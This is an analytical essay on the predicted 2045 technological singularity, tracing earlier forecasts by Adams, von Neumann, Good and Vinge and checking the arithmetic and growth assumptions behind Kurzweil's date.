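# The 2045 singularity prediction and the criticism that it is presented as inevitable

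## What the singularity means and the dates proposed before 2045

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life in ways no one can predict. Some writers expect machines to outthink everyone, while others expect people to merge with machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the process. Forecasters have proposed dates for the singularity, or for something close to it, for more than a century, and the best known is 2045.

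Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who first became known for machines that read printed text aloud and now works at Google as an "AI Visionary", proposed 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that human-level AI would come first, by 2029, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Fisher and Severini, he places the singularity on a single curve of growing order that begins with the Big Bang, and he has called it our "destiny".

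### Three meanings of the word

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where quantities such as density become infinite in the equations. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, traces the technological use of the word to the black hole, and finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of a mid-century singularity. Eden treats these as parts of one idea, but they are easier to judge as separate claims because any one of them could be true without the others.

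The simplest claim is that technological change keeps getting faster, which could happen without leading to anything superhuman. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who did more than anyone before Kurzweil to spread the idea of the singularity, described such a future in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In it, computers improve for years, until designing the next generation becomes too complex to automate and improvement levels off. The world has some very powerful hardware, but nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge thought people would probably look back on this period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

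The word "singularity" can also mean a limit on prediction. An observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, because no light escapes from inside it. By analogy, the singularity is the point past which forecasts stop working, or in Vinge's words a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had run into this limit first, when their most diligent extrapolations began to end in the unknowable. Such a limit does not require accelerating progress. Suppose a large computer network became superhumanly intelligent, which is one of the routes Vinge lists, but did so after a century of slow progress and never improved itself further. People would still have no good way to predict what it would do next.

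The intelligence explosion, finally, is a claim about a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". This argument doesn't depend on a historical trend. It would hold just as well if technology had advanced at the same slow pace for five hundred years before somebody built Good's machine. Not everyone who expects superintelligence also expects a break in history. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above the earlier appearances of more complex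 systems.

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects in the mid-2040s. The superintelligent beings of the later century would then be, in large part, us. Eden sorts singularity scenarios into two kinds. In one, artificial minds overtake people, and writers who describe this scenario mostly fear it. In the other, where Eden places Kurzweil, people use technology to amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden complains that journalists confuse the two, which is easy to do because both are called the singularity and are predicted for roughly the same decade.

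Kurzweil bases his case for the merger mostly on acceleration. He describes in some detail what comes after the singularity, including intelligence spreading out from Earth until it saturates the universe, so he does not seem to think of it as a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

### Three kinds of growth

Much of the argument over dates turns on the shape of a curve.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period. The formula is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting amount, r is the growth rate and t is the time elapsed. Money at fixed interest grows this way, so it always takes the same time to double. Something that doubles every two years is about a thousand times larger after twenty years and about a million times larger after forty.

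Those numbers are big but finite, as is the value of an exponential curve in every later year. The curve also has no point at which it takes off. It looks flat and then steep on a chart, but the place where it seems to bend depends on how the axis is scaled. Extending the chart by twenty years and rescaling it to fit moves the apparent bend twenty years to the right. Getting a date from the curve therefore requires adding a threshold, and Kurzweil's 2045 is the year in which his projection of computing power passes a level that he chose.

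Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a date that can be calculated. The formula is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is that date. The larger the quantity gets, the higher its percentage growth, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the quantity is 1 a hundred years before T, it reaches 2 with fifty years to go, 4 with twenty-five and 8 with twelve and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. T is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and a forecaster can estimate it from past data. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster used the growth of world population to estimate T as 2026. No real population can become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world by T.

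Logistic growth starts fast and levels off, following the S-curve x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). K is the ceiling and t₀ is the midpoint, when the quantity is half of K and adds the most per year. Bacteria in a dish grow roughly like this until they run short of food. Long before the midpoint, a logistic curve and an exponential one are almost identical, so a forecaster with only early data cannot tell which one the data follow.

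The exponential trend that singularity writers know best is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1975, he settled on an interval of about two years. The law is a description of one industry's progress, and no principle of physics requires the doubling to continue.

### Henry Adams: 1921, or perhaps 2025

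Sixty years before Moore, the American historian Henry Adams used a doubling curve to measure progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he wanted a measure he could count and chose coal. World output, counted as usable power, had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered "accuracy enough for his purposes."

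He admitted that he had no figures for earlier centuries. For the eighteenth, he suggested a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years, and remarked that the period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. That may be adequate for a philosophy of history, but a forecast depends almost entirely on the period, because it determines the predicted dates.

He forecast that every American alive in the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. He also expected a crisis much sooner, because another generation at the same pace would require "a new social mind". The mind had always managed to react to new forces so far, and he saw no proof that it would fail this time, "but it would need to jump". He called the law as definite and constant as any law of mechanics and thought it would not relax to suit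 human convenience. Yet he did not rule out an S-curve, since he considered that the mind might behave like a vegetable and have to reach its limits of growth.

Adams gave exact years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where a substance changes abruptly from ice to water to steam, and supposed that human thought changes in the same way. He dated the start of the Mechanical Phase to around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and took 1900 as its end. He also assumed a law of squares, under which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The Religious Phase before 1600 must then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after 1900 would last √300 years, which he put at about seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would then last √17.5,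 or about four years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in ...".

Adams's better-known date, 2025, comes from an alternative calculation. If the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, to 2000, the next two phases would last twenty years and about four and a half, and the limit would arrive in about 2025. Adams called the difference negligible, but while the length of the last phase changes by only a few months, the date moves by a century. Fisher and Severini write that Adams predicted a straight line to infinity "by or before the year 2025", which is fair but makes his forecast look more like a modern one than it was, because his first calculation gave 1921.

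A worse problem with the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years. Had he counted in decades, 300 years would be 30 decades, the Electric Phase would last about five and a half decades, and thought would reach its limit around 1978. In months, the same rule puts the limit in 1905. There is no historical reason to prefer one unit over another, so the years 1921 and 2025 are no guide to the future of thought.

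It is also unclear how literally Adams meant these dates. His comment on 1921 was "It may well be!", followed by the remark that nothing whatever is beyond the range of possibility, and he left it to the physicists to assign better values to the variables. He did not know what would come at the limit. It might be an indefinitely long stationary period, or human control of forces on a cosmic scale, with consequences as surprising as the change of water into vapour. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread Adams's mixture of science and history because they missed his love of paradox. Burich's main example is the way Adams applied the second law of thermodynamics to society, but the dates may also reflect that love of paradox, since Adams predicted the end of thought for 1921 and then treated a difference of a hundred years as unimportant.

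### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" enters this history through *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that the American Mathematical Society published in May 1958. Von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and friend of Ulam's who had helped design the first generation of electronic computers, had died in February 1957. The essay describes a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. In Ulam's recollection, von Neumann said this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

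That one sentence is the only evidence, and later writers have relied on it heavily. Eden credits von Neumann with forecasting the arrival of a singularity. But the sentence contains no date or mechanism, it refers only to an appearance, and its only basis is that technology was speeding up. It is also a paraphrase from memory. In December 1957 Ulam (1957) wrote to Robert Oppenheimer that he had drafted the essay in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. Vinge, who quotes the remark, cautiously notes that von Neumann used the word but seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. On that reading, von Neumann was talking about acceleration and a break in human affairs, and the idea of an intelligence explosion came from someone else.

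### Good's two dates

The idea of the singularity, at least in the form that later writers took up, came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good (1962) gave 1978 as the year when machines that design their successors would arrive, introducing the date with the words "For what it is worth".

Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, quotes Good's reasoning at length. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and then one with a baby Newton's for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This, he wrote, would unquestionably lead to an explosive development in science. Good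 put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, and allowed for an error of a factor of ten either way, but he gave no margin of error for the year 1978.

Three years later, Good no longer gave a specific year. In his 1965 paper, drafted in 1963, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He listed this under "conclusions", with the quotation marks his own, and explained that these were primarily his own opinions, as they had to be in a paper on such a subject at that time.

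Good had some basis for his dates. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He was sure that computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, and he thought they might eventually be a million times faster than the brain. Because the brain's parts all work at once, he expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel" and would probably contain a very large artificial neural network. This guess about design has held up far better than his dates. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole man, but he doubted that the money would come. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but did not expect anyone to spend more than about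 a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. He hoped that what people and computers could do together by about 1980 would attract large grants.

None of this establishes a specific year. Good did not fit a curve to data, and "within the twentieth century" follows from his figures only if one shares his sense of how quickly the remaining problems would be solved.

Good called it unquestionable that an ultraintelligent machine, if built, would set off an intelligence explosion. He put the chance that anyone would build one by the year 2000 at somewhat better than even. People who quote him tend to blend these two claims, but only the second is a forecast. In his most famous line, he wrote that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

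### Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030

Vinge gave the singularity its present name and meaning in 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine. Fisher and Severini call the piece the first published statement that the technological singularity is inevitable. They also note that, oddly, Vinge was surer that the event would come than of how it would happen. He wrote that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

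In his 1993 paper, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge is more careful about how greater-than-human intelligence might arise. He lists four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might, together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on its improvement, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades.

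In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that the technological means would exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast that always says "thirty years from now" can never fail, so in the text Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Neither Adams nor Good had given both an earliest and a latest date. Vinge did not state a probability, though, and "surprised" could mean anything from a one-in-five to a one-in-a-hundred chance that the event would fall outside those dates.

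He does not derive his window, but he reports on a workshop held the year before at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, and his own range falls just inside those dates. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled in power every two years, it would close the first gap in about twenty years, by 2012, and the second in about sixty-six, by 2058. Nobody at the workshop could settle how much computing a neuron does, and the date depends on it.

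Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if the second group was right, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. He also warned that the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had gone well past the power of the brain. He therefore had doubts about whether a singularity was possible and how soon it might come, but hardly any about whether people would build it if they could. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, because competitors would never pass up such an advantage.

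## How Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Vinge never derived his window. Kurzweil published his working in a few paragraphs of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity", and anyone with a pocket calculator can check it. He measures computers and brains in the same unit, calculations per second (cps), and tracks how many of them $1,000 will buy. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the argument step by step. With the multiplications filled in, it runs roughly like this:

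1. One human brain is worth about 10¹⁶ cps, or ten million billion. Ten billion people, a generous round number for the world's population, are worth 10²⁶ cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote, and he expects it to spend $1 trillion (10¹² dollars) by 2030. That is a billion lots of $1,000.
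4. A billion lots of 10¹⁷ cps make 10²⁶ cps. In the early 2030s, then, each year's new computers will have about the same capacity as all living human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. If spending stays at $1 trillion, each year's new computers will have a capacity of 10³⁵ cps, which is a billion times that of all human brains.

Kurzweil counts the last step as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and for that reason he dates the Singularity to 2045.

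He also gives a more optimistic version of the second step. With chips designed for one kind of task, and with the idle capacity of other people's computers on the internet, $1,000 might buy 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s. Yearly production would then be 10²⁹ cps.

The multiplication is correct in both versions, so the date depends on the numbers that go into it.

### How much computing a brain does

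Kurzweil estimates the brain's calculations per second indirectly, because no instrument measures them. He takes parts of the nervous system that engineers had already imitated in software, notes how much computing the imitation needed, and scales up to the whole brain.

The best known of these estimates comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, which does some image processing before it sends signals to the brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of a computer running a billion (10⁹) instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil scales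 by weight, with a factor of 75,000, and gets nearly the same answer.

He adds two more estimates. The engineer Lloyd Watts needed about 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as people do, a task that uses at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons. That again suggests 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement, took 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 cps per neuron. At that rate, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil then rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe.

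Kurzweil argues that the agreement between the methods corroborates them. It is some evidence, since different people studied different tissue. But all three estimates come from systems that handle sensation or movement, which engineers understood best, and rest on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram or per neuron. If the regions responsible for language and planning need far more, the estimates could agree and still all be too low.

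Moravec also checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one-thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he took the close match as support. But nobody has measured this efficiency. One three-thousandth seems about as plausible, and it would make the brain a hundred times more powerful than Moravec thought.

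Moravec's own figure had already grown a hundredfold, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴, which he expected in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

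The early dates failed mostly for lack of money. AI researchers worked with about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of Moravec's book *Robot*, describes a fall from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Moravec and Kurzweil both came to use $1,000 as the yardstick, which makes sense because a forecast for a cheap computer doesn't require anyone to fund a special programme. Moravec still expected human-level intelligence to come later than the cheap hardware. His 1998 paper predicted the hardware for the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

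Kurzweil had earlier reached nearly the same number by a different method. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. The 2005 book contains almost the same product, but as the number of signals that cross the brain's connections each second. Kurzweil adds that an accurate simulation needs about 1,000 calculations per signal, which brings the total to 10¹⁹ cps. He regards this as an upper bound that would matter for copying a particular person's mind, and keeps 10¹⁶ cps for matching what a brain can do.

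Estimates of the main input differ by a factor of 1,000, but Kurzweil replies that his date barely depends on it. He calculates that an error of a factor of 1,000 would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, an error of a million by about fifteen, and an error of a billion by about twenty-one. This is his strongest point about the brain, and it follows from exponential growth. The same mathematics makes the date very sensitive to the assumed growth rate.

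### The pace that 2045 requires

Suppose $1,000 buys n cps in year t₀ and the amount doubles every d years. It will reach N cps in the year

T = t₀ + d × log₂(N/n).

The logarithm counts the doublings between n and N. If N, the estimate for the brain, is a thousand times too low, correcting it adds only about ten doublings, so the error has a limited effect on the forecast. But the forecast multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time, d, so doubling d also doubles the wait.

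Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps is a billionfold increase, or 29.9 doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, computing per dollar has to double about every five months for the thirteen years until 2045.

That is much faster than anything in Kurzweil's own data. In his 2001 essay, he found that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. On the website for his 2005 book, he again gives a doubling time of about a year for information technology in general, which he says means a billionfold increase in thirty years. At that rate, a billionfold increase from 2032 would take until 2062, or until 2092 at the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years.

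Kurzweil's more optimistic figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps, makes 2045 easier to reach because it leaves only about twenty doublings, or one every eight months. But that figure relies partly on switching to specialised chips and putting idle computers to work, and the industry can make each of those gains only once. Idle computers that people already own also aren't part of the current year's production, which is the quantity Kurzweil is trying to estimate.

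His best reply is that he never assumed a constant doubling time. He thinks the doubling time itself shrinks, for reasons that belong to his law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he fitted this formula to a century of data:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The implied doubling time is about fourteen months in 2000, ten months in 2032 and eight months in 2045. In a 1998 paper, Moravec saw the same acceleration in a separate collection of 150 machines. The doubling time fell from two years after the war to eighteen months in the 1980s and twelve months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints in the graph that it would shrink further. So a shrinking doubling time was a reasonable reading of the record when Kurzweil wrote.

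Here is when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, starting in 2032:

| Doubling time after 2032 | Starting from 10¹⁷ cps | Starting from 10²⁰ cps |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2092 | 2072 |
| One year | 2062 | 2052 |
| Shrinking, as in the 2001 formula | 2053 | 2047 |
| About eight months | 2052 | 2045 |
| About five months | 2045 | 2041 |

Even with the shrinking doubling time, the lower starting figure gives a date of 2053, eight years later than Kurzweil's. His remark about errors in the brain estimate implies the same date. If a billionfold error delays the date by twenty-one years, a billionfold increase takes twenty-one years, and an increase that starts in 2032 ends in 2053. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he allowed twenty years for a millionfold gain and twenty-five for a billionfold one, but the schedule for 2045 leaves thirteen years for the billionfold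 gain.

Starting from the higher figure gives a date within two years of 2045, which is close enough for a forecast made forty years ahead. The higher figure also fits better with the rest of the book. Kurzweil's chart of computing prices shows $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ cps, one brain's worth, by 2025, and he brings this forward to around 2020 by counting specialised chips and idle computers. He also expects $1,000 to match about a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. But in the passage where he sets the date, he expects $1,000 to buy only 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s.

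Most likely, the 10¹⁷ figure covers only ordinary computing and the larger figures include the shortcuts. For ordinary computing, the sequence would then be 10¹⁶ in 2025, 10¹⁷ in 2032 and 10²⁶ in 2045. The doubling time would fall from about two years before 2032 to about five months afterwards, which does not fit a smooth curve. With the shortcuts, the sequence is 10¹⁶ in 2020, 10¹⁹ in 2030 and 10²⁶ in 2045. The doubling time is then a year in the 2020s and a little under eight months afterwards, which at least looks like a single accelerating trend.

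The charitable version of the forecast requires the shortcuts to deliver about what Kurzweil expected and the doubling time to keep shrinking until it is well under a year, though it need not fall to five months. If the doubling time had stopped shrinking at one year, the Singularity would move to the 2050s or 2060s, with his other assumptions unchanged.

### Why a billion?

Kurzweil predicts that by the early 2030s, the new computers built each year will match the capacity of all human brains combined. He says this will not be the Singularity, because it will not yet profoundly expand our intelligence.

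AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be profound and disruptive if those of the mid-2040s are. It is hard to see why they would not be, because Kurzweil has just argued that machines with the same capacity as people would be more powerful than people. They would always run at their peak, remember accurately and share their skills with one another, whereas humanity uses its 10²⁶ calculations per second poorly. If he is right, the intelligence available to civilisation would more than double within a single year in the early 2030s and grow by a larger amount each year after that.

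No known fact about brains or societies makes a billion times human capacity a better threshold than other multiples. On the schedule that runs from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps, yearly production reaches a thousand times human capacity in about 2036, a million times in about 2041, a billion times in 2045 and a trillion times in about 2049. Kurzweil could have used the same argument to put the Singularity at any of these points.

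On Kurzweil's schedule, all of these dates fall within about thirteen years of each other, so he might answer that the difference hardly matters. But that depends on the five-month doubling time. At one doubling a year, the thousandfold and billionfold thresholds are twenty years apart.

AI Impacts suggests that the number might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. That forecast seems to me unsuited to a single year, but much easier to defend.

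AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all the brains alive in that year, when he should count every computer in use. It expects annual production and the total in use to be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years. Even if nothing ever wore out, total computing capacity would be only twice the latest year's output if production doubled every year, so correcting the mistake would bring the date forward by one year.

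Another objection to Kurzweil's list of machine advantages is that, as AI Impacts notes, machines can be better than people in some respects without being better overall. Good memory and tireless operation are of little use to a system that cannot do the task. Whether it can depends on software, which Kurzweil's calculation of the date does not include.

### The date in 2001, 2005 and 2024

The 2001 essay does not include 2045 among its main dates. Kurzweil expected the capacity of one human brain to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and the capacity of the whole human race to cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. His formula reproduces all four years. He did not use the word "Singularity" for any of them, and described it as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history.

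In 2005 Kurzweil moved the third of these milestones, when $1,000 buys computing power equal to that of all human brains, from 2049 to the mid-2040s and based his date for the Singularity on it. He had halved his estimate of the brain's computing power, from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), but that accounts for only about eight months of the change. Under his 2001 formula, $1,000 would not buy the required 10²⁶ cps until late 2048, and in 2045 it would buy about a fortieth of that. The rest of the change therefore requires a steeper projection than the one he had published four years earlier. The 2005 book also includes a date closer to the original, stating that $1,000 of computing will exceed the power of all human brains by 2050.

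Kurzweil later used the billion figure to mean something different. In 2005 it was the ratio of new computers' capacity to that of human brains. By 2011 he was predicting that the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" would have grown a billionfold by 2045, according to IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. A billion times as much hardware makes people a billion times as intelligent only if intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, and the 2005 calculation gives no reason to think it does.

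In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil changed the figure from a billion to a million. He describes a future in which nanotechnology connects brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gives people "millions of times the computational power" they were born with. He keeps the 2045 date and refers readers to the trends in the 2005 book for it. The forecast on the 2024 book's jacket is a millionfold enhancement by 2045, and PC Gamer reported it in the same terms in *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

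One of the two numbers describes a year's production and the other describes what each person gains, but they can be compared. If ten billion people shared the 10³⁵ cps that Kurzweil expected the world to produce in 2045, each would receive 10²⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of one brain. A gain of a few million is hundreds of times smaller. Both numbers could be right if people used only a small part of the world's computers to extend their own minds. But if the threshold is lower and the trend is unchanged, the date should be earlier. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold reduction would move it ten years earlier.

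### Why 2029 is a separate forecast

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His test for it is a valid Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges converse with it and cannot tell it from a person. Passing requires the computing power of one human brain, which he expected to be available for $1,000 by around 2020. He expected the software to take about another decade and to come largely from studying how the brain works.

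Success in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence for 2045. It would show that engineers had found suitable software and that the hardware of the late 2020s could run it, but not that $1,000 will buy ten billion times a brain's capacity sixteen years later. Failure would be just as inconclusive, because computing could keep getting cheaper on schedule while the software ran late.

The gap between the dates also depends on the definition of a singularity. According to the jacket of the 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and vastly outstrip people by almost every measure. Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, so by his definition it would occur about a decade before Kurzweil's date.

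Kurzweil sometimes describes the singularity as Good's intelligence explosion. On the website for his 2005 book, he explains that machines with access to their own design will improve themselves in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people can no longer follow, and that this "will mark the Singularity". Such an explosion could take two years or fifty from the first human-level machine. Kurzweil calculated 2045 from the price of computing, without estimating how long the explosion would take.

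## The claim that progress accelerates by a law

Kurzweil's date requires computing to get cheaper at an ever faster rate, and the law of accelerating returns is his reason for expecting that it will. He presents it as a law of evolution in general, with computing as one case. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil states the law in a list of points that come down to five premises:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so the process speeds up.
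2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out.
4. A new method then takes over, so growth as a whole continues.
5. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, so both belong on the same curve.

He concludes that the whole process grows at least exponentially, and in his 2005 book he extends it back to the first chemical structures.

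Eden, Moor and colleagues put the wider argument more simply in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea. The argument is that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. Most of the dispute is about whether the acceleration will continue. Past acceleration doesn't establish that it will without an account of what drives the process, which Kurzweil's premises are meant to provide.

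### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of the first two premises. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

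dW/dt = c₁c₂W,

which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

To make the doubling time shrink, he adds the total amount of money spent on computers and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing power in use, and the equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂N₀e^(gt)W. Its solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

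Kurzweil claims a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The solution he prints simplifies instead to an exponential of t², which accelerates more slowly. The slip is harmless, because his assumptions do imply a double exponential, and the formula he fitted to data from a century of computers has that form.

The assumption that power is proportional to knowledge matters much more. Suppose V = c₁W^p. Kurzweil sets p at 1 and calls this conservative, because independent improvements multiply one another's effects. If they do, and p is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date, even with constant spending. But engineers may make the easy discoveries first, in which case p is less than 1. With constant spending and p = ½, knowledge grows as the square of time and computing power grows only linearly. With exponentially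 growing spending, computing power still grows exponentially, but its doubling time stops shrinking.

The model therefore produces a shrinking doubling time only if returns to knowledge do not diminish, and Kurzweil does not measure whether they do. At p = 1, spending must also keep growing, but his calculation for 2045 holds it at $1 trillion a year from 2030 onwards. He may have meant that figure only as a round number, but taken literally, it would mean a return to the constant doubling time that puts the date in the 2050s or later.

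Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti model diminishing returns in AI research in a chapter of the book that Eden and colleagues edited. They suggest that when researchers learn to imitate one part of human intelligence, they often discover that it depends on other parts nobody had studied. In their equations, machines get steadily better at every known task, but every five or eight years a share of the tasks gives rise to new ones, so the distance to full intelligence grows. In a milder version, where the later tasks matter less, the distance stays roughly level for a century. Plebe and Perconti chose their numbers for illustration, so the curves are not evidence that AI will slow down. But the model shows how a field could improve at everything it works on without getting closer to its goal, a possibility that Kurzweil's equations exclude by assumption.

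### Five computing technologies

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from 49 well-known calculators and computers built over the twentieth century. He plotted the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards. The machines spanned five technologies: the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

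Each replacement followed a similar course. *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2020) describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors, which work in a completely different way, then replaced them. Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

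The history of computing is good evidence that a trend can continue after the technology behind it reaches its limits. Anyone who argues that computing must stop improving when transistors stop shrinking has to explain why earlier limits did not stop it. But the record contains only four replacements, all in one industry and within about a century, so it does not show that a successor will always arrive.

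From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's projection also switches to the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he considered at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculation. He equates this saving with about six years of progress at the pace of the time. The switch may be reasonable for a forecast about brains, but the twentieth-century machines provide no evidence for that part of the curve.

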